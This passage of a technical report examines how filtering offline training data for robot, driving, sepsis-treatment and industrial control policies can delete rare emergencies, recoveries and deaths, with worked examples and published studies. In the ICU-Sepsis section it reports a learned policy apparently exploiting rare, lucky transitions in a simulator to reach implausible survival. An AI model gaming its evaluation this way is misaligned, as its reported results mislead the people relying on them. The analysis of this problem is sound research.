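| Machinery, through separate rules that must reflect the Act's requirements | 2 August 2028 |

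Systems on the market before the relevant date are generally exempt until their design changes significantly. Retraining on differently filtered data might count as such a change. Providers and deployers of high-risk systems meant for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if the design has not changed significantly.

### Findings that should stop a release

A team should write its stopping rules before training, when nobody yet has a promising policy to defend. The exact thresholds are a judgement that depends on how much harm a failure could do. Any of the following findings is serious enough to stop a release.

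| Finding | What would allow the release to proceed |
|---|---|
| Retention for a hazard is far below overall retention, and nobody can justify the difference | Restore the rows, or show with the tests above that the policy is as safe without them |
| No complete response to a listed hazard remains in the training data | Add real examples, or install protection that does not depend on the data |
| A kept row leads into a hazard whose data are missing, or a script marked the cut as a termination | Restore the next steps or correct the mark, then retrain |
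| Nobody can produce the removed rows | Rebuild them from the original logs and repeat the audit |
| The policy fails more often from removed states than one trained on raw data | Change the filter or the training method and repeat the paired test |
| Copies trained with different seeds choose conflicting actions in an emergency | Add data for that emergency and test the exact policy intended for release |
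| The only evidence of safety is an average return or an estimate made on filtered data | Evaluate each hazard separately on the raw log or in a validated simulator |
| The fallback has never faced the emergencies it is supposed to handle | Test the complete handover from those states, including false alarms |

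## Robots and vehicles

Most data for robot arms comes from people who steer the arm by remote control. DROID, a large public collection, holds 76,000 such demonstrations, or about 350 hours. Scripts typically drop steps in which the arm doesn't move, as well as entire runs that failed. Some teams also rank the successful runs and drop the lowest-ranked, because a demonstration that completes its task can still make the trained policy worse.

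### Scoring demonstrations by their effect

Agia, Sinha and colleagues (2025), in *CUPID*, estimate how each demonstration changes the robot's success rate, without retraining the policy once per demonstration. They first clone a policy from all the demonstrations and run it, 100 times in simulation or 25 times on a real robot. Each run gets a return R of +1 if it succeeds and −1 if it fails. For each action a′ that the policy took in a state s′, they then estimate how strongly each demonstrated step (s, a) encouraged that action:

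I = −∇log π(a′|s′)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇ℓ(s, a)

Here ℓ(s, a) is the training loss on the demonstrated step, and ∇ is the gradient with respect to the policy's parameters. The matrix H contains the second derivatives of the total loss, which measure how strongly the data as a whole constrains the parameters. If I is positive, giving the demonstrated step more weight would make the policy's action more likely. The estimate I is called an influence function.

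For each test run, the method adds up I over all pairs of steps, divides by the length of the run and multiplies by R. The demonstration's score is the average of these results over all test runs. For example, if a demonstration's influence before multiplying by R is 1 on one successful run and 2 on each of three failed runs, its score is (1 − 2 − 2 − 2)/4 = −1.25. The team decides how many demonstrations to remove, drops those with the lowest scores and trains again. Scoring a full dataset takes about as much computing as training.

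Agia and colleagues tested CUPID, a data curation method, on three simulated tasks and three tasks with a real arm. In one real task, the arm had to tuck a recycling bin under a receptacle. Two-thirds of the demonstrations slid the bin into place, and the rest picked it up first. The researchers then shifted the weight inside the bin so that sliding became unreliable. The original policy always slid the bin and failed every time. After curation with CUPID, the policy picked the bin up more often and succeeded in 84 to 88 percent of runs.

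In another task, the arm had to pull a book from a shelf, and the right way to pull depended on whether another book lay on top. The original policy relied partly on the background colour and succeeded 44 percent of the time, compared with 84 percent after curation. On a knot-tying task with demonstrations of mixed quality, CUPID raised the success rate by 38 percent.

Intuitive measures of quality were less dependable. Agia and colleagues report that these measures sometimes did worse than choosing demonstrations at random. One measure, DemInf, favours demonstrations that are diverse but have predictable actions. In the bin task, it rated the more varied pick-up demonstrations as poor, and the resulting policy kept sliding the bin. The researchers' own quality score also rated these demonstrations as poor, but combining it with CUPID gave the best results when the main problem was clumsy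 demonstrators. An emergency manoeuvre is also likely to be irregular, so filtering by a quality score could easily remove it.

The benefit of removing data also varied by task. About 15 percent of the demonstrations were enough for a simple simulated lifting task, but in another simulated task, removing almost any demonstration made the policy worse.

### Scoring single steps

Lee, Min and colleagues (2026), in *Quality over Quantity*, use influence functions differently. They compare each training step with a small validation set of desirable runs:

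score(s, a) = max g(s′, a′) · g(s, a)

Here g is the gradient of the policy's log-probability for a step, scaled to length 1, and the maximum is over all validation steps. A step therefore scores highly if it closely matches even one validation step. An average over the validation set would penalize a useful reaching movement for having little in common with a grasp.

The method scores single steps, then averages the scores within each run and keeps or deletes whole runs. When Lee and colleagues selected steps individually, the selected data had too many grasping moments and lost reaching movements and alternative ways to succeed. Selecting whole runs also produced a better policy. Similarly, Haroon and Fleming found that cloning whole safe runs worked better than cloning safe segments.

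In a simulated task with 100 successful and 100 failed runs, 99.4 percent of the steps that the method kept came from successful runs. The resulting policy succeeded 99.2 percent of the time, against 76.0 percent for the best competing method. When a real robot arm had to grasp a banana, the success rates were 86.7 and 56.7 percent. The method cannot keep a good segment of a run whose average score is low, so it will probably discard a failed run that contains an excellent recovery.

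### Whether rare recoveries survive

CUPID scores demonstrations using ordinary test runs. If an emergency occurs once in 1,000 runs, 25 runs have about a 2.5 percent chance of including one, and 100 runs about 9.5 percent. If the test runs include no emergency, the score of a demonstration that contains a rescue depends mostly on its ordinary steps, so the rescue has little effect on whether CUPID keeps or deletes the demonstration.

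In the bin task, CUPID kept demonstrations of the less common method because the test runs used the altered bin. If the researchers had tested with the original bin, sliding would presumably have succeeded, and CUPID would have favoured the sliding demonstrations. CUPID could find the better method without a successful run because failures lowered the scores of the demonstrations that had encouraged sliding. A few failed test runs in emergencies could therefore help keep a rescue in the training data.

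Lee and colleagues' method depends on the validation set in the same way. Suppose a 200-step demonstration includes a 20-step recovery, and the other 180 steps score 0.5. If the validation set contains a similar recovery, the 20 steps might score 0.9 and raise the average to 0.54. If it doesn't, they might score 0.1 and lower the average to 0.46. A cutoff of 0.5 would keep the demonstration only in the first case. Most of their experiments use only ten or twenty validation runs, so a rare recovery will usually be missing from the validation set.

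Neither study measured how many recoveries its method kept. A team can make recoveries more likely to be kept by starting some of CUPID's test runs in dangerous states, or by adding recoveries to the validation set. It can also exempt demonstrations of listed hazards from deletion.

### Removing idle steps

Robots trained on demonstrations that include pauses can freeze. *OpenVLA* reports that every demonstration in one large dataset began with an action of all zeros. Policies trained on this dataset often predicted zeros and stopped moving. Removing only the first step of each demonstration prevented this in most cases. An older model, RT-2-X, was trained on the unfiltered data and also froze often. Its users worked around the problem by taking the model's second most likely action.

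DROID contains many idle steps, partly because of the virtual-reality equipment operators used. *Training on DROID*, a guide to openpi, the robotics company Physical Intelligence's open-source code, recommends skipping steps where the robot would stay mostly still during the next sequence of actions. The code also drops stretches of movement that last less than about a second, so it could delete a brief corrective nudge between two pauses. The filter is a list of the steps to use in training, so the original data stays intact and the filter is easy to change.

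Idle actions also occur in demonstrations generated by software. *What Can RL Bring to VLA Generalization?* (2025) removed about a third of the actions from a motion planner's demonstrations, and the robot then got stuck much less often.

Cowling ran the clearest test of the effect. In his demonstrations, the operator typically waited 2.8 seconds before moving. He trained Diffusion Policy with and without these delays, and three other policies on the uncut data. The table shows how often the real arm failed to start moving.

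| Policy | Opening delay | Runs without a start |
|---|---|---|
| Diffusion Policy | kept | 106 of 110 |
| Diffusion Policy | removed | 15 of 150 |
| SmolVLA | kept | 94 of 200 |
| ACT | kept | 0 of 300 |
| π0.5, two training methods | kept | 0 of 310 |

Removing the opening delay raised Diffusion Policy's success rate from 3 to 33 percent. However, ACT and π0.5 never froze despite training on the same delays, so a team should check whether its policy has the problem before deleting anything. Cowling removed only the opening delay, so any later pauses remain in the data.

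Removing small movements throughout a run is riskier. *Exploiting Policy Idling for Dexterous Manipulation* (Chen, Brakel and colleagues, 2025) reports that 84.9 percent of a simulated two-armed robot's failed runs included idling. Filtering out small actions and having the robot carry out longer sequences of actions between observations reduced this to 3.5 percent. But these changes often lowered the overall success rate, even after extensive tuning. The paper suggests that small actions often occur where a task needs precision, such as just before a grasp.

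Keeping the small actions and nudging the arm towards its starting position whenever it stalled raised success by about 4 percentage points in simulation and by 15 to 35 points when a real robot hand had to insert a connector. Idling occurred in 90 percent of the real robot's failures, and filtering out pauses could not have helped because its training data contained none.

Thresholds can also remove slow, careful movement. *Agentic-Teacher* (2026) treats a frame as idle if the arm moves no more than 1 millimetre along any axis and barely rotates or moves its fingers. At 30 frames per second, an arm approaching a person in a straight line at 2.5 centimetres per second moves about 0.8 millimetres per frame, so the filter would delete the whole approach.

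### Robots that do not wait

Deleting idle steps from the training data can teach a robot arm to move when it should stay still. Many filters decide whether to delete a step by checking its action, so they delete a pause but keep the step that ends it. In the remaining data, whenever the arm is at rest, it is about to move.

The evidence linking this fault to filtering is indirect. In the tests by Jang and colleagues described earlier, six policies started moving without an instruction, and five of them completed an unrequested task in 30.5 to 94 percent of runs. The researchers did not train matching policies with and without idle steps, so they did not establish that filtering was the cause.

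The researchers also tried adding examples of holding still to demonstrations that had no stationary steps. In 15 percent of training samples, they replaced the instruction with an empty or meaningless one and the action with a command to stay put. The new policies touched nothing in at least 98 percent of runs with such instructions, but the arm often drifted by 5 centimetres or more, and how often it did so varied greatly between training seeds. When the instruction named an object that wasn't there, the policies always started moving. The added examples had taught them to hold still in response to certain kinds of text, not to judge whether it was safe to move.

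A less drastic filter can avoid freezing and still keep useful waiting. *CrafterDojo* (2025) trained an agent for a computer game on recordings in which half of all actions did nothing. Its filter removed short pauses and all periods of sleep but kept longer waits, such as hiding behind a stone from a skeleton's arrows. About 3 percent of the remaining actions were idle, and the agent scored 97.7, compared with 95.5 without filtering. *CrafterDojo* did not test a filter that removed every pause, so the value of keeping the longer waits is unknown.

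A pause in a real robot's data is better judged by whether the recorded state includes the reason for waiting than by its length, because an emergency stop may last only a moment. If a hand is visible in the camera image, the policy can learn to hold still until the hand leaves. A pause in which the operator was only thinking is safe to delete, because nothing in the image shows when to move again.

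### Training on failures and corrections

Some recent methods keep failures and label them. Physical Intelligence (2025), in *A VLA That Learns From Experience*, introduced RECAP, which trains on demonstrations, the robot's own successes and failures, and corrections by people who take over during a run. (A VLA, or vision-language-action model, chooses robot actions from camera images and written instructions.)

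RECAP trains a value model to predict how many steps remain until success, with a large penalty for failure. An action counts as good if the prediction improves more than expected after it. The policy then learns from all the data, with each action labeled good or bad. In operation, the label is always set to "good". On some of the hardest tasks, such as making espresso, RECAP more than doubled the number of tasks completed per hour and roughly halved the failure rate.

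Like the examples that DAgger adds, these corrections start in states that the robot reached through its mistakes. But RECAP treats every human correction as good, even a panicked one, and a lucky action can also get a good label. The reported failures were incomplete tasks, so the results don't measure whether the robot became safer around people.

Chen and colleagues use failed runs more narrowly, training the policy to avoid the actions that led to a stall. This raised the success rate by about 3 percentage points compared with learning only from successful runs. Wang and colleagues' navigation robot, described earlier, likewise used collisions to estimate values but did not imitate them.

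*Agentic-Teacher* uses programs to complete tasks that a policy has failed, then adds the successful corrections to the training data. Before training, it filters these corrections by how poorly they fit the existing policy. This may remove bad data, but the corrections that differ most from the policy's current behaviour could be discarded first.

### Cloned drivers

Developers of self-driving vehicles faced the same problems decades ago. In *Efficient Training of Artificial Neural Networks for Autonomous Navigation*, Pomerleau (1991) trained a network to steer a van by imitating a human driver. A good driver stays in the middle of the lane, so never demonstrates how to return to it. Pomerleau considered having the driver swerve on purpose and recording only the return, but this would have been slow, and dangerous in traffic. Instead, he altered the camera images to look as though the van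 was off-centre and calculated the correct steering for each.

In *ChauffeurNet*, Bansal, Krizhevsky and Ogale (2018) found that plain behavior cloning was not enough, even with 30 million examples from real driving. So they added examples in which the car had to recover from artificial disturbances, and examples of collisions and leaving the road, which they penalized in training. A filter that removes swerves and sudden steering would delete the few recoveries that occur naturally in driving data.

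*Exploring the Limitations of Behavior Cloning for Autonomous Driving* (Codevilla, Santana et al., 2019) describes cars that stopped and did not restart. In the recordings, a stationary car is almost always still stationary a moment later, so the network learned to associate low speed with not accelerating, regardless of the traffic light. Also training the network to predict the car's speed from the camera image made it rely more on the image, which reduced the problem.

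Suppose a car waits 30 seconds at a red light and records ten frames per second. Of the 300 frames, 299 show it staying still and one shows it starting again. A clone can get 99.7 percent of these frames right by never moving. If a filter deletes every frame in which the car is stationary and does not accelerate, only the restart remains of the 300. The clone would still brake for a red light, because the filter keeps the braking frames, but it would have no examples of waiting there. Keeping one waiting frame in ten would leave about 30 examples of waiting and one of restarting.

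### Finding rare events on the road

Very little recorded driving is difficult. *WOD-E2E* (Xu, Lin and colleagues, 2025) presents 4,021 segments, about 12 hours in total, recorded by Waymo's self-driving cars in situations that make up less than 0.03 percent of daily driving. At that rate, a random sample of 10,000 segments would contain fewer than three such situations on average.

Developers therefore search for such events. In a 2021 conference talk, Andrej Karpathy, then Tesla's head of AI, described 221 automatic triggers that selected recordings from customers' cars. One checked for disagreement between the radar and the cameras. Triggers also filter the data. If a car uploads only the recordings that match a trigger, recordings of unexpected dangers may never reach the archive.

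Training on far less data can make a driving policy safer if the data favors difficult situations. Bronstein, Srinivasan and colleagues (2022) trained a model to predict how difficult each recorded situation was (*Embedding Synthetic Off-Policy Experience for Autonomous Driving via Zero-Shot Curricula*). A driving policy trained on 10 percent of the data, chosen to favor difficult situations, had 15 percent fewer collisions in simulation than one trained on all of it. A 10 percent subset chosen without this priority did about as well as the full data, so most of the data was redundant.

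Cloning alone may still be insufficient in the hardest cases. *Imitation Is Not Enough* (Lu, Fu and colleagues, 2022) combined cloning with reinforcement learning, using more than 100,000 miles of city driving. Cloning alone already did well in easy situations, but the combination cut failures in the most difficult ones by over 38 percent.

### What a fault would look like

A fault caused by filtering would often look like normal behaviour in the wrong situation. A robot arm might keep lowering a part while someone's hand is underneath, or miss an object and carry an empty gripper to the basket. A car might drift towards the edge of the road and hold the steering angle it would use in the middle. The machine would probably report no error, and routine tests might not include the situation.

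Other causes can produce the same symptoms. Cowling found that five frozen Diffusion Policy models started moving in 2 of 50 runs, and in 16 of 50 when only the light was made brighter. Engineers can test whether a filter is the cause by comparing policies trained with and without it under the same conditions.

As of December 2026, no public investigation appears to have traced an accident to the filtering of training data. This is only weak evidence that such accidents haven't happened, since public crash reports rarely describe how a company prepared its data.

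The closest well-documented case involves software that discarded information while a car was driving. In March 2018, an Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The US National Transportation Safety Board found that the software dropped an object's tracking history each time it reclassified the object, which made her path harder to predict. The software also delayed emergency braking for one second to avoid reacting to false alarms. Investigators could identify these rules because they were in the car's software, but to identify a filter applied before training, they would also need the data preparation scripts and the original recordings.

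## Treatment policies learned from hospital records

Almost all the evidence about learned treatment policies comes from old records, because doctors cannot treat the same patient again under a different policy the way engineers can repeat a robot task. Filtering those records therefore affects the evidence about a policy as well as the data used to train it.

The best-known case is sepsis, a condition in which the body's response to an infection damages its own organs. Doctors treat it with intravenous fluids and vasopressors, drugs that raise blood pressure by narrowing the blood vessels, but they still disagree about how much to give and when to start. In *The Artificial Intelligence Clinician learns optimal treatment strategies for sepsis* (2018), Matthieu Komorowski and colleagues trained a policy called the AI Clinician to choose both doses. They estimated a median return of 84.5 for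 its choices and 56.9 for those of the clinicians, on a scale from −100 to 100.

### How a patient's chart becomes transitions

The training data came from MIMIC-III, a public database of intensive-care admissions at a Boston teaching hospital. For each patient, the researchers took up to 72 hours of measurements, starting 24 hours before the estimated onset of sepsis, and divided them into four-hour steps. Each step had 48 variables, such as heart rate, blood tests and urine output. A clustering algorithm then grouped steps with similar measurements into 750 states.

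The action is the total amount of fluid and the highest vasopressor dose in those four hours. Each treatment has five dose levels, including none, so there are 25 possible actions. The reward is zero until the end of the trajectory, then +100 if the patient survived and −100 if not. A patient who moves from state 212 to state 518 after moderate fluids and no vasopressor contributes one transition with a reward of zero.

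Averaging the readings within each time step can hide an emergency even when no data are deleted. Suppose a patient's mean arterial pressure is 75 mmHg for most of a four-hour step but falls to 40 for 20 minutes. With evenly spaced readings, the average is about 72, well above the usual target of 65. If the staff responded with a large dose of vasopressor, the data show a large dose given to a patient with normal blood pressure. In *Understanding the Artificial Intelligence Clinician and optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*, a reply to critics, Komorowski, Celi and colleagues (2019) concede that four-hour steps are coarse and call them an initial trade-off with the available data.

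The highest fluid dose level covers everything above 530 millilitres, so 600 millilitres and five litres count as the same action, and the policy cannot learn that one is safe and the other dangerous.

### Which patients the filters remove

The final training and validation data contained 17,083 admissions, or 88.4 percent of the eligible patients with sepsis, so the exclusions removed about 2,240. About 3,230 of the remaining patients (18.9 percent) died within 90 days. If half of the excluded patients also died within that time, the exclusions removed about a quarter of all deaths from the data.

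The code contains more detail than the paper. In *mimic sepsis*, Subramanian and Killian rewrote the code in Python and fixed many bugs. The table combines rules from the paper and the Python code.

| Rule | What it removes |
|---|---|
| No documented fluid intake | Patients with sparse charts |
| Death soon after vasopressors stopped | Patients whose doctors withdrew treatment, and possibly some who deteriorated because the drug stopped too soon |
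| Death in intensive care close to the end of the record (code only) | The fastest deaths |
| More than 10 litres of fluid in four hours (code only) | Typing errors, and possibly patients with massive bleeding |
| Lactate above 30 or blood pH below 6.7 (code only) | The reading but not the patient; a less extreme value may replace it |

The withdrawal rule is well motivated, because a policy meant to maximize survival shouldn't learn from decisions doctors make once they judge further treatment futile and stop trying to prolong life. But the researchers inferred withdrawal from the pattern of doses and the death that followed. The paper's rule covers patients who received vasopressors, were off them at the end of data collection and died within 24 hours. The rule in the Python code instead applies to records shorter than 20 steps with a high earlier dose, a final dose of zero, persistent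 organ failure and death within 90 days.

Both versions depend on the outcome. Suppose doctors stop vasopressors in 100 very ill patients. Seventy survive, 20 die after a decision to withdraw treatment, and ten die because the staff stopped the drug too soon. Of the 80 patients whom doctors were still trying to save, 12.5 percent died after the drug was stopped. The figure is 30 percent across all the records, but zero if the rule removes all 30 deaths, which makes stopping the drug look harmless. If the records noted each decision to withdraw treatment, the team could separate those 20 patients from the rest.

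The Python code also has a step meant to exclude patients who died in intensive care during data collection. The paper's list of exclusions has no separate entry for them. Without these patients, the data contain fewer examples of very rapid decline, when doctors have the least time to question a recommendation.

### Why missing entries are not random

A blood test may be missing from a record because the patient was stable and no one thought it necessary, or because the patient was in cardiac arrest and everyone was busy. Since missing entries are related to how ill patients were, a rule that drops incomplete records also selects patients by severity of illness.

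In an invented example, 1,000 similar patients receive treatment A and another 1,000 receive treatment B. Under A, 200 patients suddenly deteriorate, compared with 100 under B. Half of those who deteriorate die. Among the others, 5 percent die under A and 7 percent under B. Charts are incomplete for 80 percent of the patients who deteriorate and 5 percent of the rest.

| | Treatment A | Treatment B |
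|---|---|---|
| Deaths, all records | 14.0% | 11.3% |
| Records dropped | 200 | 125 |
| Dropped records from patients who deteriorated | 160 | 80 |
| Deaths, complete records only | 7.3% | 8.0% |

Dropping incomplete records reverses the ranking of the treatments, so a learner would choose the one that causes more deaths. The filter keeps 84 percent of records overall, but about three-quarters of those it drops come from patients who deteriorated. This is the outcome selection described earlier, even though the filter checks only whether records are complete.

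The AI Clinician researchers mostly avoided this by filling in missing readings. They carried each reading forward for a limited time, then filled the remaining gaps in the training data with values from similar records. This keeps more of the sickest patients in the data, but it can make them look healthier than they were. If a patient's blood pressure was normal at noon and no one recorded it during a collapse at one o'clock, the noon reading may be used for one o'clock too. The closest match for a patient with very unusual measurements may also be someone less ill.

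The Python code treats a missing vasopressor dose as zero. If a nurse starts the drug in an emergency and the entry is lost, a patient who recovers will appear to have done so without it. The code also fills some gaps by interpolating between earlier and later readings, so a state can contain information that the doctors did not yet have. Subramanian and Killian replaced the original method of filling gaps because its results were not reproducible. Two teams could therefore have trained on different patient states from the same charts.

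A safer approach is to keep the incomplete record, fill in the missing value and add a variable that marks it as filled in. The learner can then treat a filled-in blood pressure differently from a measured one. The marker doesn't recover the missing reading, and its meaning may change if the hospital changes how it keeps charts.

### Pruning rarely used treatments

The researchers also restricted the AI Clinician to treatments that clinicians had used relatively often. The argument for this is strong, because a rarely used treatment can look best by chance. Suppose every treatment in some state leads to survival 77 percent of the time. A treatment used only five times then has a 27 percent chance of a perfect record. If the state has ten such treatments, the chance that at least one has a perfect record is about 96 percent, and a learner that picks the highest average survival will choose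 it. With 20 uses of each treatment, the chance of at least one perfect record falls to about 5 percent.

The AI Clinician paper says that it "excluded transitions seen fewer than five times". This could refer to a treatment given in a state or to a treatment followed by a particular next state, and the difference affects which outcomes stay in the data. Suppose doctors gave a treatment 40 times in one state, and 30 patients improved, seven stayed the same and three died. A rule that counts each result separately would delete the three deaths, while one that counts uses of the treatment would keep all 40 transitions and so wouldn't distort the odds of each result.

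In *ICU-Sepsis*, Choudhary, Gupta and Thomas (2024) built a simulator from the same database and counted how often each treatment was used in each state, whatever the result. They then compared two thresholds, keeping the rest of the procedure the same. Their formula requires a count above the threshold, so a treatment needs at least six uses when the threshold is five.

| Result in the simulator | Threshold 5 | Threshold 20 |
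|---|---|---|
| Survival, best policy | 96% | 88% |
| Survival, clinicians' estimated policy | 77% | 78% |
| Survival, random choice | 74% | 78% |
| Average stay, best policy | 24.8 steps | 11.0 steps |

In the real data, 77 percent of patients survived and the average trajectory had 13.3 steps. Choudhary and colleagues consider the policy's 96 percent survival rate unreasonably high and suspect that it exploited rare treatments that had worked by chance. The policy's average trajectory of 24.8 steps supports this suspicion, because it lasts about 99 hours, while each patient's record covers only about three days. The policy was apparently moving simulated patients through sequences of states longer than any in the data.

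They also blocked some of the allowed treatments at random and measured survival again. The results varied more at the lower threshold, as one would expect if the best policy relied on a few lucky transitions.

This comparison shows that a common check, whether a model reproduces the death or survival rate under clinicians' treatment, can miss large errors about rare treatments if the model is accurate for common ones. In their 2019 reply, Komorowski and colleagues report that 22.47 percent of simulated patients died when treated as clinicians had treated them, almost exactly the real rate of 22.5 percent. But the ICU-Sepsis simulator with the lower threshold also reproduces the clinicians' survival rate, and its best policy still reaches 96 percent survival.

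A minimum count also doesn't ensure that recommended treatments are common. The AI Clinician's training set had 13,666 admissions, with about 14 steps each, so an average state had about 260 visits. A minimum of five uses is only about 2 percent of those visits. In 513 of the 750 states, more than 5 percent of clinicians had chosen the recommended treatment. Komorowski and colleagues cite this as evidence that the system doesn't recommend treatments that clinicians almost never chose. In the other 237 states, nearly a third of the total, clinicians had used the recommended treatment 5 percent of the time or less.

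A higher threshold would remove more treatments that look good only by chance, but also more of the treatments used in unusual emergencies. Choudhary and colleagues delete any state in which no treatment passes the threshold. This removed about 37 of roughly 750 states, leaving 713, plus three that mark the end of a stay. They compared survival and length of stay, but did not examine which kinds of patients had their treatments removed.

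If a patient's rare state has been pruned from the training data, the risk depends on how the software handles the gap. In tests, the AI Clinician assigned each patient to the nearest state. With the rare state missing, the same procedure assigns the patient to a more common one, and the policy recommends a treatment for a different condition without warning. Software that instead reports that it has no recommendation leaves the decision to the doctor. That makes pruning much easier to defend, but an automatic drug pump would still need some other protection.

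Another option is to penalise rare transitions instead of deleting them. *From Robotics to Sepsis Treatment* measures the average distance from each recorded state-treatment pair to its ten nearest neighbours. The 30 percent of pairs with the smallest distances keep their full reward, and the rest lose more reward as the distance grows. The learned policy can therefore still choose a rare treatment if that treatment's recorded results are good enough.

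The evidence for this method in sepsis is limited. In the last few steps of a stay, the new policy matched clinicians' choices 86.4 percent of the time, compared with 75.0 percent for plain implicit Q-learning. Over all steps, it matched them less often than plain implicit Q-learning did (64.2 percent versus 68.7 percent), and its vasopressor doses were slightly further from the clinicians' choices. These figures don't show whether more patients would survive, and if a patient died, matching the clinicians may mean repeating their mistake.

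### The dispute over the AI Clinician

In 2019, Russell Jeter and colleagues challenged Komorowski and colleagues' AI Clinician in *Does the "Artificial Intelligence Clinician" Learn Optimal Treatment Strategies for Sepsis in Intensive Care?* They found that a policy of giving no drugs often scored higher than the clinicians. Komorowski and colleagues replied that the evaluation method effectively counts only patients who received no drugs when it scores this policy, and those patients were the healthiest. Off-policy evaluation can therefore act as a filter even if the dataset is complete. Komorowski and colleagues argue that because the AI Clinician gives more vasopressor than the clinicians did, the same bias does not explain their own result.

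The two groups also used different patients. Jeter and colleagues trained their own model on 5,366 patients who had all received both fluids and vasopressors. Komorowski and colleagues object that this leaves out whether to start a drug at all, one of the hardest decisions. If every patient in the data eventually received vasopressors, a learner has no examples of patients who recovered without them. Jeter and colleagues changed both the patients and the model, so their results can't show how much the inclusion rule mattered.

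One patient in the dispute had a mean arterial pressure of about 50 mmHg for more than ten hours, with little or no increase in vasopressor. Jeter and colleagues used the case to question the learned recommendations. Komorowski and colleagues replied that unknown circumstances probably explain the treatment, and that the patient perhaps should have been excluded. They may be right, but an unexplained treatment is a reason to read the notes before removing the patient's records from the data. The doctors may have had a good reason to accept the low pressure, or may have made a mistake that a policy could learn from.

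The critics also questioned the data used for external testing. Komorowski and colleagues had excluded 331 of 459 intensive-care units because their drug and fluid records were too sparse, with fewer than six entries a day on average. They defend this as a record-keeping rule that they set in advance. Excluding units this way is less likely to hide deaths than dropping individual patients with incomplete charts, because it doesn't depend on how each patient fared. Still, the results may not apply to hospitals with poorer records, which may also differ in staffing and treatment.

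Gottesman, Johansson and colleagues (2019) took a broader view in *Guidelines for reinforcement learning in healthcare*. Komorowski is a co-author, so the paper is partly the field's criticism of itself. Its three questions are whether the data include everything that influenced the doctors' decisions, how many patients actually support an estimate, and whether the policy will behave as intended with new patients. Filtering can change the answer to each. Even with seventeen thousand admissions, a recommendation for an unusual patient may rest on only six uses of a treatment.

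### Learning from deaths

Deaths can also help a learner identify treatments to avoid. Fatemi, Killian and colleagues developed this idea in *Medical Dead-ends and Learning to Identify High-Risk States and Treatments* (2021). They define a medical dead-end as a state from which the patient will die whatever treatment follows. Their method gives a reward of −1 for death and zero for everything else, with no discounting. The resulting value Q_D(s, a) lies between −1 and 0, and −Q_D(s, a) is the lowest probability of death that later treatment can achieve after treatment a in state s. A safe policy must then satisfy

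π(a|s) ≤ 1 + Q_D(s, a)

Suppose 18 of 20 patients die after a treatment, even with the best available care afterwards. Q_D is then −0.9, so the policy may choose that treatment at most 10 percent of the time. If a filter removes the records of 12 deaths, six of the eight remaining records are deaths, and the limit rises to 25 percent. If it removes every death, the limit rises to 100 percent and no longer restricts the policy. A second estimate, with a reward of +1 for survival, provides a check on Q_D.

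This approach suits medicine because doctors rarely experiment, so records may be enough to show that a treatment is dangerous even when they are too limited to identify the best one. But the evidence is observational, so a drug that helps may look deadly if doctors give it mainly to dying patients and the charts don't record how ill they were.

Withdrawn treatment is a particular problem in hospital records. If doctors usually stop treating patients in a certain state because they expect them to die, nearly all of those patients will die, and the state will look like a dead-end even if some could have recovered. Deleting their records removes evidence of real danger, but keeping them without labelling the withdrawal can teach the learner to predict death because doctors expected it. One option is to keep each record up to the decision to withdraw treatment and mark the cut as a timeout,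 so that the learner estimates what would have followed from similar patients whose treatment continued.

### Trials and medical-device rules

*MIMIC-Sepsis* (2025) makes data preparation easier to inspect by providing public code that selects patients and standardizes their clinical variables. Researchers can change one exclusion rule in this code and train the same policy again. They could extend the ICU-Sepsis comparison, which covered rare treatments, to early deaths, withdrawn treatment and incomplete charts.

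As of December 2026, no randomized trial appears to have shown that a policy learned offline improves survival in sepsis. *Optimal Vasopressin Initiation in Septic Shock* (Kalimouttou et al., 2025) used reinforcement learning to decide when to add a second vasopressor. Patients whose treatment matched the learned rule were less likely to die, but the study used past records, so differences between the patients could explain part of the result. A prospective trial in 2023 tested a learned insulin policy on 16 hospital patients with type 2 diabetes. Their blood sugar improved, but a trial of that size is very unlikely to include a rare emergency.

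In draft guidance from January 2025, the US Food and Drug Administration asks manufacturers of AI-enabled medical devices to describe how they collected and processed their data, including their criteria for inclusion and exclusion. The agency also asks whether the data represent the intended patients. The European requirements on data gaps described earlier will apply to high-risk AI in medical devices from August 2028.

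A manufacturer could answer these questions with a table that lists, for each exclusion rule, how many patients it removed, which treatments they had received and how many of them died. The table should also show whether a doctor could apply the rule at the bedside. A hospital can restrict a device to adults because it knows each patient's age on admission. It doesn't know which patients will die within 24 hours, so a policy trained without those patients will still be used to treat them.

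## Industrial plants, power and buildings

Many industrial plants have a separate trip system that shuts equipment down when a reading crosses a fixed limit, whatever the controller is doing. Hospital treatment lacks this protection, so engineers may accept gaps in training data that would worry a doctor. Whether they should depends on what data are missing and what the trip system can stop.

### What plant records lose before training

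Plants keep sensor readings in a database called a historian. To save space, a historian usually stores a new reading only if it differs enough from the last stored one, or from a straight line through recent readings. This compression keeps large jumps but loses small oscillations, and a slight, growing vibration may be the first sign of a failing pump.

Compression can also reverse the apparent order of events. Suppose the pressure stays at 10 bar until a valve closes at 12:09, then reaches 14 bar at 12:10. If the historian stored only the readings at 12:00 and 12:10, and a script draws a straight line between them, the interpolated pressure at 12:08 is 13.2 bar. The valve then seems to close in response to a pressure rise that its closing caused.

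Resampling to regular intervals hides short events, as the four-hour steps did in the hospital records. A ten-second pressure spike from 10 to 16 bar raises a five-minute average by 0.2 bar, and a script that takes one reading every five minutes has about a 3 percent chance of catching it.

Analysts then commonly remove start-ups, shutdowns, trips and maintenance, because the plant behaves differently at those times. The remaining data show little stress, since operators keep a plant within narrow bands. Six 20-minute upsets a year total two hours, or about 0.02 percent of the time. Keeping only periods of steady load deletes most of those two hours, and an outlier filter may delete the rest. The deleted rows may include the rare expert adjustments that Jiang and colleagues try to preserve.

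Trips need special treatment. Suppose a reactor overheats while the operator keeps feeding it, and the trip system shuts off the feed, so the temperature falls. If the log records the operator's command but not the trip, a policy trained on the log may learn that continued feeding cools a hot reactor. Deleting the rows after the trip prevents this mistake, but deleting the rows before it also removes the evidence of what led to the trip. It is safer to end the trajectory at the trip, mark it as a termination and attach a penalty.

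### Coal-fired boilers

*DeepThermal* (Zhan, Xu and colleagues, 2021) describes a system trained offline and installed at four coal-fired power plants in China. It recommends settings for valves, fans and other equipment so that the coal burns more completely. The reward weights combustion efficiency at 0.8 and lower nitrogen oxide emissions at 0.2, and training separately penalizes violations of limits on load, pressure and temperature.

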